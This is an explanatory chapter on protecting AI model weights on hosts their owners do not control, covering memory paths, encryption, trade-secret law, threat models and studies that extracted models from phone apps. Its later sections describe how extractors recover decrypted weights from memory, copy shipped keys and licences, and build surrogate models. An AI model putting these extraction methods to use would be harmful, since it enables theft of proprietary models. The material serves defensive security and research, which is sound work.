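# Protecting AI models and agents on machines their owners do not control

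## What there is to protect, and why ordinary safeguards stop short

Model protection is the branch of computer security that tries to stop people from copying trained AI models. It is hardest when a model runs on a machine the model's owner does not control, such as a customer's phone, a hospital's server or a GPU (the processor that does most AI arithmetic) in someone else's data centre. The host is that machine and whoever administers it, and a host is untrusted if its owner, administrator or operating system may try to copy the model. Model owners have commercial reasons to accept such hosts. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes owners who rent a cloud provider's hardware, move the model closer to its users so that answers arrive faster, or install it on a customer's premises.

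### The weights and their route through a machine

Someone copying a model wants its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A language model is a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and each layer holds several large matrices of weights. Running the model on an input, called inference, means turning the input into numbers and multiplying them by one matrix after another. The architecture specifies the matrices and the order of the multiplications. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026), a study of how the widely used serving program vLLM starts up, notes that architecture and weights are usually stored in separate files. Anyone who has both, along with the necessary hardware, can run the model.

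The size of a model's weights is the number of weights times the bytes used to store each one. Common formats use 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, so a model of 1.5 billion weights takes up 3 gigabytes (GB) and a model of 70 billion takes up 140 GB. Owners often shrink models by quantisation, which rounds every weight to fewer bits. At four bits, the same two models need 0.75 GB and 35 GB. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that flagship phones now run four-bit models of up to about 4 billion weights, so the smaller example fits on a phone and the larger one needs a server.

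The 140 GB model starts as a file on a disk. In the tests in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026), a server read its disk at 4.9 GB per second, which would bring the whole file into main memory in about 29 seconds. The operating system tends to keep the file there, in the page cache (main memory that holds files the system has read). *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment with software loading a 16 GB model. While the page cache still contained the weights, the software was ready in about 11 seconds, whether the file lay on local storage or on a network drive. After the cache was emptied, the start took 138.5 seconds from local storage and 201.2 seconds from the network. The page cache therefore holds a second copy that the model's owner has to protect from theft, and that copy stays until the system needs the space.

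The weights cross a link from main memory to the GPU. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* measured a transfer rate of 25.3 GB per second, at which a 140 GB model takes about five and a half seconds to cross. A model of that size usually has to be spread over several GPUs. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes disguising the layout of GPU memory, describes these transfers as unencrypted and regular in pattern, and reports that the weights then remain in large contiguous regions of GPU memory. On a phone, the main processor and the GPU generally share one memory, so the route is shorter.

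Then the arithmetic begins. For every token it generates (a word or a piece of one), the GPU multiplies each weight matrix $W$ by a list of numbers $x$:

$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

Generating a token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, according to *LazyWeights* (2026), or about 140 billion operations for the 70-billion model. The GPU can calculate faster than its memory can deliver weights, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. Each token needs a pass through the complete model, so Patel and Singh estimate the maximum speed by dividing memory bandwidth by model size. An H100, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA, reads 3.35 terabytes per second, which for the 35 GB version gives at most 96 tokens per second for a single user. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion. All the weights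 must still be in memory, because the next token may need a different selection.

### The cost of making and the cost of copying

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both leading models of 2023. Yet a network running at 5 GB per second can copy Meta's 130 GB Llama-2-70B in 26 seconds, according to *Enabling Efficient Serverless Inference Serving for LLM* (2024). A 3 GB model would take four minutes over a 100-megabit home connection. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights then needs only the model's architecture and computing power for inference. The structure of the weights may reveal the architecture, and RAND puts the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

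Weights are also the easiest part of a model to protect by technical means. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that research know-how can leave a company in a brief conversation, whereas weights form a single digital artifact. RAND also counts their size as an advantage for the defender, since terabytes of data are easier to monitor than a few pages. Most of that advantage disappears on an untrusted host, because the person who would monitor the network may be the one copying the weights, and a model that fits on a phone is small to begin with.

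A customer's employee has already caused one such loss. In late January 2024, files named miqu-1-70b appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised version of an old Mistral model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the copy equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most of the first tests by users.

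### What an administrator can read

The operating system enforces file permissions, passwords and separate user accounts, the everyday safeguards on a computer. It also keeps each program's memory separate. Each program has its own set of addresses, and the processor uses a table to translate each address into a location in physical memory. One program cannot read another's data because its table has no entry for that data. But the kernel, the core of the operating system, writes those tables and can add an entry for any piece of memory. An administrator can make it do so by attaching a debugger to a running program, saving an image of memory to disk, or loading a module into the kernel.

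Rented machines have a further layer beneath the operating system, called the hypervisor. This software divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and keeps another set of tables that assigns physical memory to each of them. The company that runs the hypervisor can read everything in a virtual machine's memory, even if the customer is its only administrator. Some security tools depend on this access. In virtual machine introspection, the hypervisor searches a virtual machine's memory for signs of an intruder. *RealmEye* (2026) starts from the problem that the traditional method stops working once hardware prevents the hypervisor from reading that memory.

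The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, states in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) that a breach in one layer can undo the security of every layer above it. Protection built only in software therefore fails against the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a kernel module that isolates a process but can be disabled by another kernel module. The Consortium concludes that protection has to start in the hardware, with trusted execution environments, which are processor features that isolate code and memory even from the operating system. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* also argues that conventional computing leaves models unencrypted and exposed to administrators. NVIDIA and several Consortium members sell this technology, so their claims for it need checking. The weakness they describe can be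 established without relying on their word, because the host controls the tables that govern access to memory.

### What encryption covers

Data can be at rest in storage, in transit across a network, or in use by a processor. The Consortium described protection for data at rest and in transit as common practice, and protection for data in use as "the new frontier". The European Union's data-protection supervisor (EDPS) identifies the same gap in *Confidential computing*, noting that unauthorised people may access data while a cloud service processes them in clear text.

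Symmetric encryption is the usual tool for protecting bulky data such as weights. A single key, typically 256 bits (32 bytes) long, both scrambles the file and restores it. The method of scrambling is public. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and designers have followed this principle ever since. A model owner who follows Kerckhoffs's principle does not rely on an unusual file format or an undocumented scheme for security, and assumes that the attacker also knows the model's architecture. Keeping 140 GB of weights secret then only requires keeping the 32-byte key secret.

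Disk encryption protects against outsiders who steal the disk, and network encryption protects against eavesdroppers. Neither protects the data from the machine that has to read it. With ordinary disk encryption, the operating system decrypts the weight file as it loads it, which leaves unencrypted weights in the page cache. Network encryption ends at the receiving software, so it does not cover the link between main memory and the GPU.

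The multiplication needs the true numbers too. If a cipher turns the weight 0.37 into a random-looking string of bits, multiplying that string by the input produces a meaningless result. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore treat full access to the weights as a requirement of inference. The one exception they know of is homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted numbers, but in June 2025 they judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference.

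### What the law adds

A licence can forbid a customer to copy the model or pass it on, but it binds only the customer who signed it, and the owner must notice a breach before enforcing it. Against everyone else, AI companies increasingly rely on trade-secret suits. Lawyers quoted in *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (Schliep, 2026) attribute this partly to the scarcity of other intellectual-property protection for AI.

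Trade-secret law, however, requires the owner to have guarded the secret. Under the United States Code's trade-secret *Definitions* (2021), information qualifies only if its owner "has taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret" and if it derives economic value from not being generally known. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, lists reasonable measures as a separate element. The European Union's 2016 directive sets a similar condition.

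Courts do apply it. In January 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the claim of a woman who said OpenAI had taken ideas she developed in its public chat tool. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* explains that when she typed in her ideas, she shared them with a company that owed her no confidentiality. The ruling does not bind other courts, and it did not deal with negotiated confidentiality terms, which a company shipping a model to a business customer would normally have. Still, an owner who sends out weights without a contract or encryption has a weak case.

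Even a well-guarded secret may be hard to defend in court. The statute treats theft and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper means but expressly excludes reverse engineering, so an owner who wants to forbid reverse engineering must do so by contract. The plaintiff must also link the defendant to the taking. In June 2026, a court dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI over techniques that an engineer had allegedly disclosed in a recruiting presentation. It held, among other things, that passively receiving a secret is not misappropriation, as Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains. Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* argues that if the suit had continued, xAI would have struggled to show that a particular stolen file or method had shaped anything inside a rival's model. A thief who runs copied weights privately behind his own service would leave similarly little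 evidence visible from outside.

A court judgment also does not bring back a leaked file. The Mistral files were still online when VentureBeat wrote about them, and Mensch's public response to the person who posted them was "might consider attribution".

### The precedent of copy protection

Companies that sell software and films faced this problem long before language models existed. They give each buyer a complete work that the buyer's own machine must read, and they want to allow use but prevent copying. Model owners therefore borrow methods from cryptography and operating-system security, such as encrypted files, keys inside tamper-resistant hardware, and programs rewritten to be hard to understand. These methods have a mixed record. Every licensed DVD player had to contain a key to the discs, and in 1999 programmers who had extracted a key from a software player released DeCSS, a program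 that decrypted the films. The cipher was also weak, but even a stronger one would have needed a key inside the player.

Models depart from this precedent in four ways, and each affects which of the borrowed methods can work. First, inference reads all the weights repeatedly. A software company can keep an essential routine on its own server because the program on the buyer's machine calls it only occasionally. A model that uses all its weights for every token has no part that is used so rarely. If the owner withholds a matrix, the host must wait for the owner's server at every token. If the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, the system must decrypt them as fast as the GPU reads them, which on an H100 means terabytes per second.

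An approximate copy is also good enough for a thief. A program with small errors scattered through its instructions will not run, but weights tolerate a great deal of rounding. Patel and Singh report that GPTQ, a quantisation method, cuts each weight to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy, and the copy that leaked from Mistral's customer was quantised. A thief can therefore settle for a surrogate model, which performs about as well as the original without matching it weight for weight, and a defence that hides only the finer digits of each weight gives little protection.

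Many private models start from a public checkpoint, a published model that a company trains further on its own data, and an attacker can download that checkpoint too. Mensch said that Mistral had retrained the leaked model from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had already released. An attacker who knows the starting point only has to find how the private weights differ from it. If the owner has disguised the private weights, the attacker can use the public ones as a reference for undoing the disguise. How much the checkpoint helps depends on how much the further training changed the weights.

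Finally, an outsider who collects enough questions paired with a model's answers can train an imitation on them without access to the weights. Using a word processor, by contrast, does not reveal its source code. Protecting the weights is therefore useful only to the extent that a thief could do more with them than with the answers alone.

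## Deciding whom the protection must hold against

A threat model is a written statement of what an owner wants to protect, who might attack it, what those attackers can do, and what outcome would count as theft. Owners should write it before choosing a method, because a measure that stops one attacker may not stop another. For example, encrypting a phone's storage protects its data from a pickpocket but not from the phone's own user.

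### Three places to run a model

Suppose a company ships a 1.5-billion-parameter model inside a phone app. Every customer receives the complete weight file, and the host is the phone's user, whom the company has never met. A second company installs a 70-billion-parameter model on a business customer's own server, in the customer's building. A third company runs the same model on GPUs it rents from a cloud provider, and its customers only send questions over the network.

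The number of hosts matters as well as their character. One successful theft from a phone is enough to make the model available to everyone online. If 1,000 users independently try to steal it, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 per cent. A business customer, by contrast, is a single host whose identity the owner knows and who is bound by a contract.

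### What the attacker might take

Weights are the most important asset to protect, but if the owner started from a public checkpoint, only some of them may be private. A common way to fine-tune a checkpoint, or train it further, keeps each public matrix unchanged and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices. If the public matrix has 1,536 rows and columns and the thin ones have eight columns each, the correction takes 2 × 1,536 × 8 = 24,576 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million in the public matrix. All the private weights are in the corrections, which are about 1% of the size of the public matrices. A thief who has downloaded the checkpoint needs to copy only about 30 MB of corrections instead of 3 GB, so limits on outgoing traffic offer little protection.

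The architecture is worth hiding only if it is new, and a model fine-tuned from a public checkpoint has the same architecture as that checkpoint. The serving code, which loads the weights and runs the multiplications, needs protection from tampering more than from being read, because an attacker could substitute a version that writes out the decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) as normally open to all parties, and warn against putting secrets in the program because anyone could find them by reverse engineering.

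Owners often keep the decryption key, the smallest asset, in a key management system, a service that decrypts data for approved programs without revealing its keys. They must then protect the list of who may use the service. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an intruder takes over the model owner's administrator account at a cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights in storage, adds himself to the list and has the service decrypt the weights, so he doesn't need to break the cipher. A threat model should therefore name everyone who can edit that list.

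### Ranking adversaries by their access

An outside intruder has the least access, with no account on the machine, and must get in over the network through a software flaw or a stolen password. Another cloud tenant already runs programs on the same physical machine, but in a separate virtual machine, and needs a flaw in the hypervisor or a leak through shared hardware to see outside it. A cloud administrator can read tenants' memory through the hypervisor, but usually works under an employer's supervision. A machine's owner with full software control can replace the operating system, attach a debugger and keep trying to break the protection for months with nobody watching. An owner who also has physical access and the right equipment can probe the wires between processor and memory.

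Attackers can gain more access than they start with. For example, an intruder who exploits a flaw in the kernel gains an administrator's powers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore assume that the attacker, through a break-in or an insider, controls everything outside the TEE, including the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Cloud companies can limit their administrators' powers. Amazon designed its Nitro System to prevent all staff access, and an outside firm reviewed that claim, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that such controls are hard for outsiders to verify.

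| Adversary | 1.5-billion model in a phone app | 70-billion model on a customer's server | 70-billion model on a rented cloud GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Yes, but can simply install the app instead | Yes, through the customer's network | Yes, including through the model owner's cloud account |
| Other tenant | Other apps on the phone | Only if the customer shares the server | Yes, unless the model owner rents the whole machine |
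| Cloud administrator | No | No, but the customer's IT staff have similar powers | Yes |
| Machine's owner with full software control | Yes, the user | Yes, the customer | Yes, the cloud company |
| Machine's owner with physical access | Yes, the user | Yes, the customer | Yes, the cloud company's data-centre staff |

The last two rows are "yes" for every deployment, so the deployments differ mainly in how likely the machine's owner is to attack. A cloud company that stole a client's model would risk its whole business. A phone user who takes an app apart at home risks very little, and the model owner will probably never find out. The business customer is in between, because the contract deters the company but may not deter every employee, as Mistral discovered.

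In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI models in mobile apps, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) classify adversaries by the part of the system they can access. An input-level adversary controls only the model's input. A model-level adversary has the stored file and can copy or alter it. An execution-level adversary observes or interferes with the program as it runs, for instance by copying decrypted weights out of memory. Huang and colleagues consider model-level attacks often more practical, because the developer ships the file to every device and an attacker can work on his own installation. They judge execution-level attacks practical on a phone the attacker owns, but harder against someone else's phone or against hardware isolation.

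Huang and colleagues consider input-level attacks less practical, since users normally control what goes into their own phones. That is sensible when the attacker wants a stranger's app to misbehave, but it does not apply to theft, where the user is the attacker and can feed in any input. They describe a method that records an app's answers and trains a substitute model on them, but they list it under attacks that provoke errors and leave it out of their section on model stealing. An owner worried about copying should count it as theft. A single phone user can therefore attack at all three levels, and a defence at one level leaves the others open.

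### Ranking adversaries by their resources

Two attackers with the same access may differ greatly in skill and money, so access alone is not enough to describe an attacker. RAND's 2024 report on model weights ranks attacks by the resources behind them and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system is at a given level if it can probably withstand the corresponding kind of attack.

| Level | Attacks that the system can probably withstand | Typical attackers |
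|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professionals, and capable groups pursuing a low-priority target |
| SL3 | Operations by crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
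| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest nation-states |

To work out what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing to military takeover. The experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), usually assuming the victim was an average technology company with only SL1 protection. RAND generally introduces a countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so the requirements for SL4 and SL5 are less certain.

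RAND wrote the levels for companies that develop frontier models. The levels cover on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model, but only the building's operator can carry out many of the measures, such as guarding the data centre and logging visitors. SL2 already calls for weights to stay on servers and off local devices, so an app that stores its model on a phone cannot meet it. SL2 also leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. A customer's administrators have an insider's access to a model on the customer's server, so an owner who wants protection against them needs at least SL3.

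At SL4, RAND adds confidential computing where it is available, which means running the model inside a TEE. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND requires at the top two levels that the TEE resist physical attack, that the key for the weights be created and kept inside it, and that its code be audited and signed in advance.

The definitions have not changed since publication. A June 2024 revision added acknowledgments, corrected some formatting and expanded an appendix. In 2026, RAND published a report on algorithmic insights, which it describes as an extension of the earlier framework. The report sets out five separate levels for research know-how, based on 44 attack methods.

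The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit organisation founded in 2025, has begun to turn the top level, SL5, into a detailed standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years and up to $1 billion on a single operation. Its main use case is a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. The draft puts the model's weights on a network with no external connections, in a facility built to standards for handling classified information. Nobody could run a phone app or a public cloud service that way, so a company that needs SL5 for a model has to keep the model on machines it controls.

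### Three parties that distrust one another

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish the model owner, the data owner who sends in questions, and the service provider who supplies the machine. Each treats the other two as potential attackers. The model owner wants to hide the weights and architecture from the data owner and the service provider. The data owner wants to hide the questions and answers from the model owner and the service provider. The service provider wants to assure both owners that it can see neither the model nor the data.

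One program has to read both the model owner's weights and the data owner's questions. If the model owner supplies that program, the data owner cannot be sure that it does not keep copies of the questions. If the service provider supplies it, the model owner has the same worry about the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend source code that all the parties can inspect and a build process that always produces the same file from the same code. Each party can then compile the program and compare the result with the published version.

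NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides these roles further and lists, for each party, what the others trust it to do and what they withhold from it:

| Party | Trusted to | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Define the approved program and protect the model | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs |
| Enterprise data owner | Decide which data may enter and what the service may log | Unencrypted weights and model keys |
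| Platform operator | Keep the machine available and launch the program correctly | Unencrypted weights, model keys and decrypted memory |
| Key-release authority | Enforce the policy for releasing keys, and keep an audit record | Administration of the host, by default |

The remaining parties are the supplier of the confidential-computing software, the application developer and the end user, none of whom normally gets the model's keys either. One party may fill several roles. On a customer's own server, the customer is both the data owner and the platform operator, and on a phone the user is both. The model owner must then protect the model against a single party that has a legitimate reason to use it all day and fully controls the machine it runs on.

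The protection in this arrangement depends mostly on the key-release service. Before releasing the key, the service checks an attestation, which is a signed hardware report of which code is running. NVIDIA concedes that the design does not hold if an attacker compromises its administrator. A customer who ran the service could release the key to himself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic go further and say that if anyone but the model owner controls the service, and only software policies protect it, the owner can no longer be sure that the weights are confidential.

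NVIDIA also excludes a malicious program supplied by the model provider, applications that log customers' data, and physical attacks, which matter most on a customer's own server. The platform operator can always switch the machine off, which inconveniences the model's users but does not give the operator a copy of the model.

### An exact copy or one that is good enough

A thief can settle for a surrogate, so defining theft as the recovery of every weight is simple but too narrow. If a defence hid one weight in a hundred of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the thief could fill the gaps by retraining. The copy might do the same work with 15 million different weights, yet the defence would count as successful under that definition.

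Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, judge theft by the performance of the attacker's surrogate model. Their attacker owns the device and lets the software run correctly, but records everything that passes through the unprotected GPU, where the weights appear only in disguised form. He also identifies and downloads the public checkpoint, and queries the model to collect labelled examples, typically fewer than one per cent as many as in the original training set. Zhou and colleagues exclude GPUs with built-in confidential computing and leaks through hardware, so their attacker corresponds to an owner with full software control but no laboratory equipment.

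The attacker wins if

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\text{surrogate}) \ge \mathrm{Acc}(\text{original}) - \delta$$

where Acc is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly and δ is 0.05, or five percentage points. If the original scores 92 per cent, a surrogate has to reach 87.

A five-point drop in accuracy can more than double a model's errors. If the original is 97 per cent accurate, the rule accepts a surrogate at 92 per cent, which makes eight errors in every hundred answers instead of three. That may not matter for sorting customer reviews, but a medical product with that many errors might lose its market. Zhou and colleagues chose the five-point figure for classification tasks, in which a model picks one of a fixed set of labels. A 70-billion-parameter chat model has no single accuracy, so its owner would have to choose the tasks that customers pay for and set a margin for each.

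A surrogate's score is also hard to interpret without knowing how well the attacker could have done without the disguised weights. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure two reference points. The black-box baseline is the public checkpoint fine-tuned on the one per cent of task data, with no protected weights. The ceiling is the private model, undisguised and fine-tuned on the same data. Across ten combinations of model and task, with models of 86 million to 1.54 billion parameters, the baseline averages 62.51 per cent and the ceiling 91.11 per cent. A surrogate has therefore gained almost nothing from the disguised weights if it scores 64 per cent, and nearly everything if it scores 90 per cent. Zhou and colleagues' own attack scored close to the ceiling against the earlier schemes they tested.

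One way to express this is the share of the gap that the attacker has closed:

$$g = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(\text{surrogate}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{baseline})}{\mathrm{Acc}(\text{ceiling}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{baseline})}$$

On the averages above, a surrogate with 77 per cent accuracy has closed about half the gap. Zhou and colleagues instead divide the surrogate's accuracy by the baseline's, which gives a ratio that is harder to compare between tasks. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the older language model BERT has a baseline of 45.80 per cent and a ceiling of 84.67, so a ratio of 1.26 means an accuracy of about 58 per cent, well short of the original. The 1.54-billion-parameter model has a baseline of 72.36 and a ceiling of 91.41 on the same test, so the same ratio means an accuracy of about 91 per cent, almost equal to the original's.

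The baseline may also be unreliable. On SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, a model with about half a billion parameters reached a baseline of only 51.17 per cent after training on roughly 670 examples, barely better than chance. That may reflect poor training more than a lack of useful public material, and the published accuracies come from single runs. Zhou and colleagues call the baseline an empirical reference point and claim no formal guarantee for it. An owner who runs this test should train the baseline as well as a determined thief would. If the baseline comes within five points of the original, hiding the weights will not prevent theft by this definition, because a thief can get close to the original's accuracy without them.

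## Encrypting the model file, and why decryption exposes it

A company that ships a 1.5-billion-parameter model inside a phone app can encrypt the model file (0.75 GB at four bits per weight) and have the app decrypt it when a user needs the model. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) report in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* that Samsung's Knox and Apple's Core ML both offer this. Both use AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), the most common symmetric cipher.

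### How authenticated encryption works

AES scrambles 16 bytes at a time, so developers combine it with a method for long files, often one called GCM. The encrypting software picks a nonce $N$, a number it has never used with the same key before. It joins the nonce to a counter and runs AES on the result, once for each 16-byte block of the file. The outputs form a stream of random-looking bits. Wherever the stream has a 1, the software flips the corresponding bit of the file, an operation written ⊕:

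$$C_i = P_i \oplus \mathrm{AES}_K(N \,\|\, i)$$

Here $P_i$ is a block of the model file, $C_i$ is that block encrypted, $K$ is the key and $i$ is the counter. An app with the key and the nonce generates the same stream and flips the bits back. The 0.75 GB file has about 47 million blocks. An update needs a new key or nonce, because otherwise both versions would share one stream, and anyone who had the first version in plain form could compute that stream and decrypt the second.

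Flipping bits hides the weights but does not prevent tampering, since changing a bit of the encrypted file changes the same bit of the decrypted one. Authenticated encryption, such as GCM, therefore adds a 16-byte tag computed from the key and the whole encrypted file. The app recomputes the tag and rejects the file if the tags don't match. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) overwrote only 16 bytes in one of Apple's own models on a jailbroken virtual iPhone (one without the usual restrictions on its user). The model's answer changed for seven of eight test inputs, and they observed no check of the file while the system was running.

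Small models take little time to decrypt. In tests by Nayan and colleagues, a Pixel 6 phone decrypted a 1 MB file in 0.02 seconds. At that rate, the 0.75 GB file would take 15 seconds. This is probably an overestimate, because fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the decryption time for small files.

### Where to keep the key

The simplest place to put the key is inside the app. Every customer then receives the same key along with the file it decrypts, so one user who finds the key can publish it for all the others. Licences have the same weakness. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, found that app developers who bought a model from a specialist vendor usually shipped the licence unprotected in the app. The vendor's software checked the licence before decrypting the model, so a copied licence could open the model in someone else's app. They found 60 cases of different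 companies using the same licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies, and considered illegal use likely.

A developer can instead keep the key on a server and send it to the app after the user logs in. Each customer can then have a different key, and the developer can count devices and refuse suspicious requests. Vendors charge more for licences without this control. When Sun and colleagues wrote, the vendor Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline on any number of devices. It charged $10,000 for up to 10,000 online authorisations of software that locates facial features. The phone must connect at least once, which is awkward for an app meant to work offline. The server also cannot distinguish a genuine app from an altered one without attestation by the phone's hardware.

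Many phones can also keep keys in hardware, either in an isolated part of the main processor or in a separate chip called a secure element. Android apps have had access to such storage through the Android Keystore since 2011. An app can use a key there without being able to read it. To protect a model this way, the phone's hardware creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one to the developer's server. The server uses the public key to encrypt the 32-byte file key, which only that phone can then decrypt. But hardware key stores are too slow for bulk data, so the app normally receives the file key in its ordinary memory and decrypts the 0.75 GB model file itself.

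Many developers do not use trusted hardware even to protect their users' data. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2025) analysed 490,119 Android apps. Among apps whose developers declare that they process sensitive user data, 56.3 per cent do not use trusted hardware, and only 5.03 per cent of apps that collect such data use a secure element. The study covers all kinds of keys, so the figures for model keys could differ.

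### From encrypted file to plain weights

Wherever the developer keeps the key, the app goes through roughly the same steps when a user opens the feature:

1. The app reads the encrypted model from storage.
2. It obtains the file key from its own code, the server or the hardware key store.
3. It reserves a region of memory, decrypts the model into it and checks the tag.
4. The inference library locates the layers and matrices in the decrypted data and prepares them for the processor or GPU.
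5. The phone multiplies the user's inputs by the plain weights until the app no longer needs the model and releases the memory.

From the third step on, the whole model is in ordinary memory, where anyone who controls the operating system can read it. Apps often leave the decrypted copy there longer than necessary. Of the 15 models that Sun and colleagues describe individually, 12 were still complete in memory after the app had finished using them. Wiping the memory promptly would give a thief less time to copy the model, but the decrypted weights must still be in memory during inference.

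Adding more layers of encryption does not help either. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too. The app had to remove every layer before it could use the models, so Sun and colleagues were still able to recover them.

### Measurements of real apps

Researchers look for models in apps through static or dynamic analysis. In static analysis, they unpack the app without running it and search its contents for model files. Software can do this for thousands of apps, but encryption defeats it unless the key is also in the package. In dynamic analysis, they run the app on a device they control and observe what it holds in memory. File encryption does not prevent this, but someone has to get each app to load its model. Huang, Zheng and colleagues classify static analysis as needing only model-level access and dynamic analysis as needing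 execution-level access.

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and identified 1,468 that contained models. To find out which models were encrypted, they measured each file's entropy, the average unpredictability of its bytes:

$$H = -\sum_{b=0}^{255} p_b \log_2 p_b$$

where $p_b$ is the share of bytes with the value $b$. Random data scores close to the maximum of 8, and so does encrypted data. Plain model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Sun and colleagues set the threshold at 7.99 and excluded compressed files, which also look random.

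By this test, 602 apps, or 41 per cent, left their models unprotected. Of the 6,522 model files, 4,254 were unprotected, which is 65 per cent, although Sun and colleagues give the figure as 77. Among apps with models, 26 per cent of those on Google Play encrypted them, compared with 66 per cent of those in the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

They then tried dynamic analysis on 82 apps that appeared to encrypt their models. They managed to start the AI feature in 29 of them and recovered unencrypted models from 18. The paper's abstract gives the success rate as 66 per cent, but 18 out of 29 is 62 per cent. Because vendors sell the same model to many developers, the recovered models affected 347 apps. Many of the apps in which they couldn't start the feature required a local phone number or bank account. This requirement hinders a researcher testing many apps, but would hardly hinder a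 local competitor who wants one particular model.

Nayan and colleagues later ran the same static tool on about 210,000 app packages from 2020 onwards. These contained 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. The tool found 48.81 per cent of all the models, and 33.83 per cent of the distinct ones, in plain form, and the share in plain form rose over the four years they charted. They call these results consistent with the earlier study, but they compare shares of models with shares of apps. Counted by models, the unprotected share is lower than the 65 per cent in the earlier study. The two samples came from different mixes of stores, so comparing them cannot show whether developers have become more careful.

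Nayan and colleagues had less success with dynamic analysis. They found 27 distinct encrypted models in formats the earlier tool could handle, tried it on ten chosen at random, and recovered no complete, usable model. They could not instrument some apps, others required foreign phone numbers or bank accounts, and the tool had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. This small trial of one tool mainly shows that such attacks take manual work, and the weights may still have been in memory.

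Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, also had trouble recovering usable models. In a pilot study, the method from *Mind Your Weight(s)* failed on nearly half of the encrypted models, partly because the recovered files lacked the input and output descriptions needed to run them. They therefore recorded what each app exchanged with its model and used it to fill in the missing descriptions. They wanted to help app stores protect models in published apps by adding watermarks, hidden marks that help prove ownership. This required extracting each model, altering it and putting it back, which worked for 327 of 403 apps from Google Play. Since most models in such apps are unencrypted, the result mainly shows how accessible unprotected models are.

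A stolen model is not always immediately useful, because the thief may not know what inputs it takes or what its outputs mean. Automation has reduced this problem. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites DeMistify, a tool that extracts models from apps and reuses the services around them. It ran 82.73 per cent of the models.

Even a company that controls both the hardware and the operating system may leave models in readable form. Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 model files and related data files from Apple's operating systems and found readable weights in 368. The collection includes copies of the same model from several platforms. In 43 of the 281 raw weight files, the sampled values were all identical, which makes those files weak evidence. Excluding them roughly halves the volume of exposed data. The models perform tasks such as sorting text messages and predicting battery charging, and Apple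 may not consider them worth hiding.

Sun and colleagues recovered models no larger than 20 MB, far smaller than a language model. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which covers language models on phones, describes the same problem of unencrypted weights in memory but relies on an earlier study of mobile apps for evidence.

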